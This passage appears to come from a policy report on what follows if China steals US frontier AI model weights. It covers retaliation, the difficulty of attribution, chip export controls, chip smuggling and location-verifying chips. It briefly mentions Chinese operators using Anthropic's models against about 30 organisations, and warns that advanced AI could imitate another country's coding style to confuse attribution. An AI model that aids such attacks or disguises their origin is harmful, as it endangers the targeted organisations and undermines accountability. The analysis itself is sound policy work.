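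If China used the stolen model in an attack, the US response would depend more on the damage than on where the model came from. In 2025 Chinese operators used Anthropic's models against about 30 companies, agencies and institutions without needing to steal the weights. Lohn said they relied on ordinary tools and techniques. The United States is not publicly known to have retaliated in kind. If an attack killed people or cut off electricity, Washington could call it a use of force, and the eleven thefts would be almost no guide to its response.

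Even then, officials would have to show who had launched the attack. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. If China had its own model of similar ability by then, it would be even harder to prove that the attackers had used the stolen one.

### How chip controls could limit a stolen model

Because a thief needs chips to run the weights, the United States could still limit the use of a stolen model. If both countries had the same model, what each could do with it would depend largely on how many copies it could run. On current estimates of computing power, American users could run roughly five to sixteen times as many copies as Chinese users. That advantage would matter most for automated research and least against a small team of hackers.

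Chip controls also affect what the thief can build next. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, The Business Times reports. A lab in that position would have more reason to steal weights, because the theft would spare it a training run it could no longer do itself. So the controls could make theft more tempting, even though they could also make a stolen model less useful.

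Chinese companies have also evaded the controls. Lohn said they had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips and that the agency responsible for stopping them was short of money. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

The November blacklisting of Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting chips to China, shows how much a listing's effect can depend on its wording. In Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, the former White House official Chris McGuire says the listing will have essentially no effect on the company's access to Nvidia chips. It lacks a designation that covers goods made abroad, and most of these chips come from Taiwan. But according to the article, a separate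 rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. That seems right for the best chips, but weaker ones may not be covered, and a thief with enough of them could still run a stolen model.

Chips that report their location would be harder to divert. Nvidia and other companies are testing such systems, and the Foreign Affairs essay says regulators could use them to find and shut down hardware outside agreed boundaries. Lohn thought some location checks would probably be worth the cost, even if smugglers found ways around them. The checks would not help with chips already in China that lack the feature, or with chips made by Huawei. New controls imposed after a theft would take effect slowly, as the thief's existing chips aged and demand for computing grew, so most of the limits on a stolen model in its first few months would have to come from controls already in force.
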